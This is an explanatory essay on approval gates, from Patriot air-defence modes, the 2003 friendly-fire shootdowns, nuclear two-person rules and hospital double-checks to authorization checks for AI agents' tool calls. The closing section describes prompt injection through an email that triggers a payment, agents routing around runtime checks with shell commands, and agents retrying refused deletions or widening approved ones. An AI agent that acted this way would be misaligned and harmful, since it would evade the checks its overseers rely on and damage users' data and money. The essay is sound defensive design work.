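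Suppose a radar picks up an aircraft flying towards a defended airfield. The aircraft does not answer the coded radio query from identification friend or foe (IFF), the system military aircraft use to recognize each other. Nothing else about it meets the criteria for a friendly or a hostile aircraft, so the crew labels it unknown.

Under weapons hold, the crew can track an unidentified aircraft but must wait for an order to fire, unless the aircraft attacks or shows that it is about to. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire without a further order, but only if new evidence identifies the aircraft as hostile. Under weapons free, the crew may fire at once, because nobody has shown that the aircraft is friendly.

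Weapons free thus reverses the default. A friendly aircraft with a broken radio is safe under the other two statuses as long as it stays unknown, but under weapons free its silence exposes it to attack. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same weakness in mechanisms that permit everything not recognized as forbidden.

Commanders might still choose weapons free because weapons tight lets some attackers through. In an invented example, 200 friendly aircraft are returning and 1% have a faulty transponder, the device that answers IFF queries. Ten enemy aircraft are approaching, and crews can confirm seven as hostile. Under weapons tight, the crews can fire only at those seven. This protects all 200 friendly aircraft unless someone mislabels one, but three attackers get through. Under weapons free, the crews can fire at all ten attackers, but also at the two friendly aircraft with faulty transponders.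 If one of the three unconfirmed attackers might be carrying a chemical or nuclear weapon, a commander could accept the risk to those two aircraft.

The table shows when a crew may fire without a specific order, assuming no aircraft has attacked the crew or shown that it is about to.

| Label on the contact | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | No | No | No |
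| Unknown aircraft | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile aircraft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missile heading for the crew | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the status makes no difference. The manual says that any unit directly threatened by a missile, "friend or foe", may normally engage it, and the US Air Force paper describes self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. This is reasonable because a crew that had to ask permission could be killed before the answer came. But if the label in the last row is wrong, no status, including hold, prevents the crew from firing.

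### Consent and veto

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The system has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it finds and classifies targets but fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

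*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that includes both arrangements. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires at level six but not at level five. Level five therefore requires approval for each shot, while at level six the only approval required is the earlier decision to switch the system to automatic.

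The difference is greatest when the crew does not have time to check every track (the radar's record of a moving object). Suppose ten tracks appear at once, nine of them missiles and one a false alarm, and the crew can judge only five. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire at the other five, at least four of which are missiles. In automatic mode, it fires at all five of them, with an even chance that one is the false alarm.

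Some defences need an automatic mode because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm human operators. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), accepts this but objects to where the Army used the mode. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted it from Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost anything in view would be an enemy warhead and commanders would tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft, civilian traffic and enemy missiles share the sky. In automatic mode, its crews had few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

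When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers then upgraded the system to engage ballistic missiles, which move too fast for a person to manage each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was hit, and the Army came to trust the mode more than he thought it should. He warned officials about this in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness to what happened in 2003, but his warning cannot be hindsight.

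A veto depends on someone paying attention at the right moment. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have watched a system work correctly for weeks tend to stop checking it. When something goes wrong, they need time to understand the situation before they can intervene. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

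Requiring consent does not remove this problem. A crew trained to trust the computer may approve whatever it proposes, and then the two modes produce the same shots. In Hawley's experience, the rule that people must keep "positive human control" of such weapons has not helped much either, because it can amount to having someone sit at the console.

### A Tornado labelled as a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado strike aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, was descending through about 18,000 feet when an American Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew members.

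The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened on the ground. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared as a new track. The symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement for self-defence and launched.

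The label was wrong for two reasons. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, although only Iraq's mattered in this war, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The aircraft's IFF had also failed, probably because it had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked that the switches were set correctly, and ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight.

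The crew's own check could not catch the error. Patriot's classification already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew gained no new evidence when they queried the aircraft and heard nothing. This was a common-cause failure, because the same broken transponder contributed to the classification and made the check fail.

Coalition aircraft also used an older, unencrypted IFF code, and a query using it might have worked, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, possibly in part because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider picture of the sky that other units had. That picture could have shown two aircraft flying home together. According to an analysis on The Cove, an Australian Army website,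 the other Tornado's IFF was working, and the crew would probably have overridden the label had it known the two were a pair.

According to The Cove, the battery was under weapons tight, the status that is supposed to protect unidentified aircraft. The British summary mentions only the self-defence rules. The result would have been the same under either, because both permissions depended on how Patriot classified the target, and its classification satisfied both. Weapons tight allowed the crew to fire at a target identified as hostile, and the self-defence rules allowed it to fire at a missile heading towards it.

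The gate was therefore not independent of the action selector. A commander outside the battery had set the status, which limited what could be done to each class of target. But Patriot classified the Tornado, and so determined which of those limits applied.

The Cove's analysis recommends a stricter status for batteries that are cut off from the wider picture. This would help prevent many mistakes, such as labelling a friendly aircraft as hostile. It would not have saved this Tornado, because even weapons hold allows a crew to fire at a missile it believes is attacking it. Better evidence for the missile label would have helped more. The British investigators thought the criteria for that label should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. They also thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.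 But waiting could have got the crew killed if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

The official inquiries agree that the crew followed the rules. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, whereas the British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors, most of which concerned Patriot, its crew's training or the planning of the airspace. The British account explains more, because a failed transponder by itself only makes an aircraft unknown, and it was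 the broad criteria that led to this one being classified as an incoming missile.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. As Hawley describes, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could still detect and classify targets, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. The commanders could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode instead, but a ballistic missile leaves little time for an operator to authorize each engagement.

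Unlike a weapons control status, this gate physically prevented a launch, and an officer outside the batteries could decide when to open it. It failed later in the same invasion, when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter.

The sequence began when electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the battle at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare in case they had to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and Patriot already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

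There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. The interceptor, a PAC-3 Patriot missile, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target's expected position. The seeker found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft.

Nobody had selected the F/A-18 as a target before the launch. The automatic mode was limited to ballistic missiles, which should have kept aircraft safe, but the limit applied only to the track's label, not to whatever the seeker found at the end of the flight. Target selection was split between the ground system and the missile, and the limit covered only the ground system's part.

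The tactical director's order makes sense under the joint manual, in which commit authority covers preparation and engagement requires a further decision. He intended the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, his order had the effect of a decision to engage. Hawley says that the director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board found that there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley considers this unfair and based on hindsight. The board may have been right about the evidence, but aborting the missile was the last chance to undo the mistake. The gate had already failed, and the aircraft's safety depended on someone realizing very quickly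 that an order to prepare had fired a missile.

### When arming becomes release

Three conditions must hold before a missile leaves its launcher. The system must have a target, the launcher must be armed, and someone or something must release the shot:

launch = target selected AND launcher armed AND shot released.

In semi-automatic mode, the operator normally supplies the third condition, the release, last. Even if the launcher is ready and the target is chosen, the missile does not leave until the operator consents. In automatic mode, the release is given in advance, so the missile leaves as soon as the other two conditions are met.

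Before the Tornado was lost, launchers normally stood ready, so in automatic mode a new target would trigger a launch. Once the launchers were put on standby, Patriot could select a target in automatic mode and wait, and the order to make the launchers ready would then trigger the launch.

The standby arrangement could have worked as a form of consent if everyone had understood "ready" to mean "fire". The person giving the order would then have looked at the pending target and judged it genuine first. Instead, people still understood the order as preparation, even though it now allowed Patriot to fire. The order also didn't specify a target, so Patriot could fire at whatever it had already selected and anything it selected afterwards, until someone returned the launchers to standby.

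On Minuteman missiles, enabling and launching remain separate steps. An officer who enables a missile by mistake has time to discover the error, because the crew still has to turn the keys.

Several changes would restore that separation in a system like Patriot. The crew could switch to semi-automatic mode before arming the launchers. The system could discard all pending targets when a launcher became ready, so that it had to select them again on fresh evidence. The authorization could cover a single track, leaving all others blocked. Each of these changes takes time, which is scarce against ballistic missiles, and discarding targets helps little if the same interference immediately produces the same false track. At a minimum, the console could show the person about to arm the launchers what would fire.

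The disk example from the start of this account can fail the same way. Suppose the agent's command to delete the backup has been refused, but a script retries it every minute. The administrator plans to discuss the request with a colleague and enables deletion beforehand, so that it will be ready once they agree. Within a minute, the script's next retry deletes the backup. The administrator had kept the authority to arm but did not know that a command was waiting.

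### Taking the authority away

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. This removed the exception that had led to the Tornado being shot down, which let a crew fire without authorization if it believed a missile was attacking it.

Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the restriction also weakened the defence against them. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Its units launched no more missiles during the invasion, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so the effect on missile defence was never tested. The lack of further friendly-fire losses is weak evidence in favour of the restriction, because Patriot launched no missiles that could have hit a friendly aircraft.

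Other changes dealt with the labels themselves. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft use a live query after take-off to check that its IFF was responding, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the equipment could fail. The US Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions, accepted that the system can be wrong, and began teaching crews to question its classifications. These measures make the evidence for a decision more reliable without making crews wait for permission. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews met situations outside their training.

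In January 2017, the Air Force also still kept the authority to approve every Patriot shot. The joint manual published that April recommended delegating authority over ballistic missile engagements to the lowest practical level, because there is so little time to act.

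## How much protection does a second person add?

The Air Force required Patriot crews to get approval from a distant headquarters before firing. Another safeguard is to require two people at the same step, so that neither can act alone. The US military applies this two-person rule to the maintenance, transport, and launch of nuclear weapons. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the Air Force's stated aim that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. In practice, a second person is much better at preventing unauthorized procedures than incorrect acts.

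### Inside a missile launch centre

A Minuteman crew consists of two officers who work 24-hour shifts about 60 feet underground. If a launch order arrives, they open a safe, take out codes, and compare them with the codes in the order to confirm that it is genuine. Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life* shows one of these safes in Montana in 2015. The safe has two locks, and both officers are needed to open it.

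At Delta One, a Cold War launch centre, the commander would have called out each letter of the code and the deputy would have verified and repeated it, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The two officers then had to turn their keys at the same moment, in switches 12 feet apart so that one person could not reach both. On today's Minuteman III, the crew must turn a key and three other switches together, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. When officers demonstrated the procedure to journalists in February 2025, each of them needed both hands (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

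A crew that does all this casts one vote, and a launch requires a second vote from another crew. Knight-Boyle writes in *All the King's Weapons* that five crews share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and that any two crews can launch them. One crew therefore can neither launch alone nor prevent a launch by refusing.

This arrangement costs little readiness. Suppose each crew has a 10% chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling when a valid order arrives (an invented figure). If the launch depended on two particular crews, it would fail 19% of the time. When any two of the five will do, it fails only if at least four are missing:

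5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.00046, or about once in 2,200 launches.

Knight-Boyle points out that a launch could go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. That is true if the six make up three whole crews. But both officers in a crew must act, so four refusals in four different crews would leave only one vote on the ground. Even then, an airborne command post could launch the missiles.

### Sharing an act, a secret or a check

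Launch officers turn their keys together as a single act. Both must be present and willing, but neither has to check anything the other has done.

Two people can instead each hold part of a secret, as with the split combinations on some nuclear weapon locks. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, describes how crews kept the code split even when they changed it, with each person entering one half. Older U.S. Air Force safety rules applied the same idea to groups by barring any single courier or installation team from holding all the code information needed to launch a weapon.

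If two people each hold half of a four-digit code, either one has only 100 possibilities left to try, which cuts the 28 hours of guessing in the earlier example to about 17 minutes. Giving each person a four-digit number and making the code their sum, added digit by digit without carrying, is safer. For example, if one person holds 7350 and the other 7571, the code is 4821. If the numbers were chosen at random, all 10,000 codes remain equally likely to someone who knows only one of them.

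Checking another person's work demands more, because the second person has to know what correct work looks like. Air Force rules for "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons, where nobody may work alone, require each member of a pair to know the task and to be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly. A guard who knows nothing about warheads could stop a technician from walking off with a part, but would not notice a part installed backwards.

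### Why the President needs no second person

The two-person rule does not apply to the President, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. In *The President and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) argues that the system is designed to guarantee that the President, and only the President, can always give the order, rather than to restrain the President.

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. In 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson insisted on a civilian veto over the targets of the first atomic bombs. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred further atomic attacks without his explicit permission. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in 1948.

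Today the usual argument for sole authority is speed. Experts estimate that a President warned of incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide. If a second official had to agree, and that official was dead, unreachable or opposed, the United States might be unable to respond. Knight-Boyle also doubts that the Constitution allows an unelected official to veto the commander-in-chief's decision. The Secretary of Defense, a common choice for the second official, is the President's appointee and so might be a weak check.

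The argument against giving one person sole authority is that this person can be mistaken, ill or reckless, and must decide under great pressure on warnings that are never certain. Former officials interviewed by Knight-Boyle think it very unlikely that a President could start a nuclear war on a whim. Officers at the command centre would ask questions, and the law obliges them to refuse an unlawful order. One of the officials, Greg Weaver, sees much less protection against a President who becomes erratic during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

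Launch crews cannot fill this gap. They can tell whether an order is authentic, but they know almost nothing about why the President gave it. Wellerstein recounts that Major Harold Hering lost his job in 1973 for asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

In 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger may have tried to add a second person informally. Knight-Boyle reports that Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to clear any nuclear order with him or the Secretary of State. Wellerstein wrote in 2016 that nobody had substantiated the story. Even if it is true, commanders had no legal duty to put Schlesinger's instruction above the President's order.

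Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would require a second party only for a nuclear first strike. One would require approval by Congress, and the other would require the Secretary of Defense to certify that the order is valid and lawful. The need for speed is a weak objection to these bills, because a President who raises the idea of a first strike usually has time to consult. Knight-Boyle replies that officials might disagree about whether an enemy attack was already under way, and that the dispute could cause delay. That could happen in a crisis but is very unlikely outside one. The case for sole authority is therefore stronger for retaliation than for first use, although the constitutional objection applies to both.

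### What two checkers miss

The protection a second official would add depends on how often that person would make the same mistake as the President. The same is true of any pair of checkers. If each misses an error with probability m and they err independently, both miss it with probability m². When m is 0.1, one checker misses 10% of errors and two together miss 1%.

Real checkers often miss the same errors, because they read the same smudged label, had the same training or trust each other. The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers who always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is

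m² + r·m(1 − m).

The formula would also hold if the second checker copied the first one's answer in a share r of cases and checked afresh in the rest. An error would then get past both with probability m in the copied cases and m² in the others. The overall probability is r·m + (1 − r)·m², which is the formula rearranged.

With m = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the result is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. The second checker still catches almost two-thirds of what the first one misses, but nearly four times as many errors get through as would if the two checkers' misses were independent. That ratio is higher for more careful checkers, as the table shows.

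| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

The table assumes that people stay equally careful when they gain a partner. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote *The Limits of Safety*, has argued that they may not, and that extra safeguards can therefore make a system less safe. Safeguards can share a cause of failure, which raises r, and people can shirk when they know that someone else is also responsible, which raises m. One careful checker who misses 10% does better than two independent checkers who each miss more than about 32%, since 0.32² is roughly 0.1. If r is 0.3, that threshold falls to 22%.

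### Six warheads nobody looked for

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota collected twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles hung from two pylons, six on each, and none should have carried a nuclear warhead. Planners had swapped one pylon for another, but the change did not reach the document the crews used. They picked up the original pylon, whose six missiles still had nuclear warheads.

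A cruise missile looks the same from the outside whether or not its warhead is nuclear, so someone has to shine a flashlight through a small window and read the marking. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each have verified the payloads, but none of the four did so properly.

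Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) describes how some of the checks failed. The convoy crew began hooking up the trailer before the inspection in the storage building was finished. One airman, who had not seen anyone check the second pylon's missiles, asked a coworker whether it was "good to go" and accepted a yes. The control centre did not consult a database that would have flagged the pylon. The B-52's radar navigator checked only one missile, on the harmless pylon.

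The bomber stayed at Minot overnight, flew to Louisiana in the morning and sat there for about nine hours without a special guard. That evening a Barksdale airman looked through the window of one of the missiles and saw a nuclear warhead. About 36 hours had passed since the crews first opened the storage building.

If four independent checks each missed 10% of errors, only 1 in 10,000 errors would get past all four. But the Minot checks shared causes of failure. People believed the missiles were harmless, and shortcuts had become routine. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes on the first inspection before any other work began, but they had got used to starting the other work during the inspection to save time. Some people the Defense Science Board questioned did not think "verify" meant physically looking. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to sign for bomber weapons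 by serial number when it received them, although it kept this rule for intercontinental missile warheads.

A simple model shows why more checks of this sort would not have helped much. Suppose everyone shares a false belief and nobody really looks on 1% of occasions, and on all others four independent checkers each miss 10% of errors (both percentages are invented). The total chance of a miss is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or just over 1%. A fifth or sixth checker would barely change that, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared belief.

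The airmen at Barksdale also expected the missiles to be harmless, but one of them followed the procedure and looked at the warhead. His check was independent because it relied on the warhead's marking rather than on what others had told him.

The Air Force's investigation found that the B-52 crew could not have armed or launched the weapons. Every check at Minot failed because of the false belief, but the separate controls on arming stayed in place.

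### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check at least the high-risk drugs before the first nurse gives them. Nurses do this every day, so researchers can count how often the check works.

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses in a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses did each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

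Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse "primed" the second by sharing information that could influence the answer, such as by announcing the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. The procedure at Delta One was also primed by this standard, since the deputy heard each letter before confirming it.

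Where policy required double-checking, it made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. This is evidence against primed checks, but 36 cases are too few to judge independent ones.

For the other 1,577 doses, nurses chose to double-check about a quarter, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something specific to look for. But more careful nurses may also ask more often, and the two explanations are hard to separate in an observational study. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 double-checks.

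Results from other studies vary. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of those three, from a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with double-checking. An Australian trial of 129,234 doses, rated fair, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, but it relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors.

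Another of the good studies was a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Of the pairs who had to double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of the pairs who single-checked. Double-checking did better than independence would predict, since two checkers who each miss 91% of wrong doses should both miss 83%, and these pairs missed 67%. The difference may be due to chance or to the choice of drugs, because the double-checking group handled insulin and the other group a sedative.

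The simulated emergencies in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* produced 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, overstates this finding by citing them as having shown that double-checking is ineffective. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* agrees that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. This position is reasonable because most of the checks researchers have measured were either not independent or not clearly defined.

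Koyama and colleagues mention several reasons why nurses check poorly. The task becomes automatic, each checker may rely on the other, and junior nurses may hesitate to correct senior ones. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, adds interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, a lack of free colleagues and a belief that the risk is low. It recommends requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

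### Rogues, robbers and routine

The two-person rule works best against someone acting alone. A launch officer who wants to start a war must recruit the other officer and then a second crew, and risks being exposed each time they ask. If one officer in 10,000 were willing (an invented figure) and such officers could not choose their partners, both members would be willing in only one crew in 100 million. The military also screens people for mental and personal reliability before they work with nuclear weapons.

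Robbers can defeat the rule with help from accomplices or by threatening both holders at once, as Pedersen shows with several robberies. In 1855 thieves stole gold from railway safes that each needed two different keys, after insiders helped them make wax impressions of both. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. An insider told the robbers who the guards were, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both men until they gave in. In 2004 a gang threatened the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast, and the officials used their keys to let the gang empty the vault.

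A second person adds little protection when both people share a false belief or the task has become routine, because the second person is then likely to agree without any persuasion. Having the second person examine the evidence directly and reach an answer before hearing the first person's helps. After Minot, the Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers with serial numbers and storing nuclear weapons apart from missiles without nuclear warheads. Separate storage might have prevented the mistake even if every crew had skipped its checks, because the crew would have had to go to the nuclear store to get the wrong pylon.

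## How can a gate be built around an AI agent?

A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete a backup by itself. To delete one, an agent's model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as "delete file" and the file's path. Ordinary software, called the runtime, reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. Selection and release therefore already happen in separate software, so a gate can go between them.

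*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should decide what to authorize at each tool call, because nobody knows at the start of a task which calls the agent will make. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Three places for the gate

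A developer can put the gate in the prompt by telling the model to ask before it deletes anything. The model then decides whether the rule applies and whether the user has agreed. Everything else in its input, including web pages and emails from strangers, can influence those decisions. Training makes models more likely to obey such rules but cannot guarantee it. The rule can also disappear, as it did when the agent at Meta summarized its conversation and lost the instruction to wait. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, a user who says "don't push" can lose that protection in the same way. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces.

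A check in the runtime examines each tool call before running it. The model still chooses the tool and its arguments, but it cannot get past a fixed rule by persuasion. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such check, the Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke's own company built. The check compares each call with written limits, such as a spending limit, and blocks the call if the limits are unavailable. It takes a median of 53 milliseconds. Google's Agent Development Kit lets developers add their own check at the same point.

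A runtime check fails if the agent can get the same result another way. A rule that covers only the "delete file" tool doesn't stop the agent from deleting files with a shell command. A check can also fail if it runs in the agent's own process, because someone who had taken over the agent could produce the approval as well. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten runtimes and found that most run their approval code this way.

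The service that holds the data or money can also do the checking, as Microsoft's cloud does with the Resource Guard. The model can then influence only the request it sends. The check covers every route to the data and can use the data's current state. But the service often receives only a valid credential with the request, so it cannot check whether a deletion is related to the user's task. In the *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) design, the service saves an agent's request as a draft unless someone has enabled automatic execution for that tool for a limited time.

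Surapani and colleagues write that a check near the model can use more information about the task, but one near the resource is harder to get around. They recommend using several checks. For a higher-consequence action, the last check belongs at the service, because the agent may find a route around any earlier one. The service then needs some proof of what the user or administrator approved.

### The confused deputy

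A confused deputy is a program that, through a trick or a mistake, uses authority it was given for one purpose to serve another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The payment service correctly identifies the second agent by its valid credential and makes the payment, even though the instruction came from a stranger's email.

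A mistake can have the same effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user told it to "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's.

Many agents run with all of their user's permissions. The user then arms the agent by logging in, and nobody can withhold a separate right to act. If the user is an administrator who can both delete backups and approve deletions, the agent can do both too. Telling the agent to seek approval first changes little, because the service will accept the deletion even if the agent never asked.

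One way to build a gate is to keep credentials away from the agent. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which a gateway holds the passwords and keys. A manifest lists the operations an agent may request and the points where a person must confirm, such as before the agent sends an email or transfers money. If the manifest doesn't mention network access, the agent gets no network functions.

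An agent can combine permitted operations into a forbidden one, for example by reading a confidential file and then writing to an outsider. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read untrusted content should lose its right to make changes until someone authorizes it again. This would have stopped the invoice attack, but an assistant that answers email would need new authorization for almost every reply.

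### A grant for one exact action

The code for a permissive action link unlocks a bomb for any target, and the order to bring Patriot launchers to ready did not name a target either. Software can tie an approval to its target. The approver issues a grant, a record that allows one specified action, and the gate applies a four-part test:

run = exact match AND not expired AND not used AND conditions still hold.

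European payment rules already require something like this. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that authorizes an online payment must be linked to the amount and the payee that the customer sees, and changing either one invalidates the code.

Their own gateway applies the idea to agents. It runs on a separate machine, rewrites each tool call in a standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the call changes. The user's phone signs the fingerprint. The gateway then runs its stored copy of the call, so the agent cannot change the arguments after approval. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) also saves the complete call when it asks for approval, lets the agent do other work while it waits, and then resumes from the saved copy. Much existing software lacks this protection. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which Kodathala and colleagues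 could measure it, four let someone change an action between its approval and its execution.

Expiry and single use limit how long an unused or stolen grant remains dangerous. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify that a grant starts as issued and ends permanently as consumed, expired or revoked. Checking the grant and marking it as used have to happen in a single step, or two copies of a request could both pass the check before either had marked the grant. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded.

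A failed attempt should also use up the grant. A payment service may transfer the money and then lose its connection before reporting success, so a retry could pay twice. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions, includes this rule. It also proves that every protected call uses up one unused permit for that exact operation and those exact arguments. The proof assumes that the permits come from a trustworthy source and that no call can bypass the check.

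### Three backups become thirty

Suppose an administrator approves a single deletion of three named backups within the next ten minutes. Before the deletion runs, the agent calculates that it will not free enough space and changes its request to thirty backups. The new request has a different fingerprint, so the gate blocks all of it, including the three backups the administrator had approved. It does not delete just those three, because the administrator might not want a partial deletion. The agent can return to the original request or ask for a decision on the thirty.

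The list can also grow without any change to the request. If the administrator had approved a command to delete every file whose name begins with "old", and 27 more such files had appeared afterwards, the command would still match its fingerprint. Wu and colleagues therefore require every detail that affects the result to have one settled value before anyone decides, so the grant in this case would have to list the files.

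An agent could also make ten requests for three backups each, all of them exact and none alarming on its own. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway therefore keeps a running total. By default, once a user's agents have made five changes or spent $200 within ten minutes, the next change needs a new approval, and no standing permission can replace it.

Finally, suppose the request stays at three backups, but a newer backup turns out to be corrupt, which makes one of the three the last good copy. The deletion should not go ahead, even though the grant is exact, current and unused. The gate can stop it only if someone thought beforehand to include a condition in the grant, such as "a newer, tested backup exists".

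### Approvals that go stale

Two 2026 designs focus on what changes between approval and action. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a company that approves marking an invoice as paid and then puts the vendor on a blocklist. This removes the reason for the approval, though the request itself is unchanged. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a numbered version of the facts behind it, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval.

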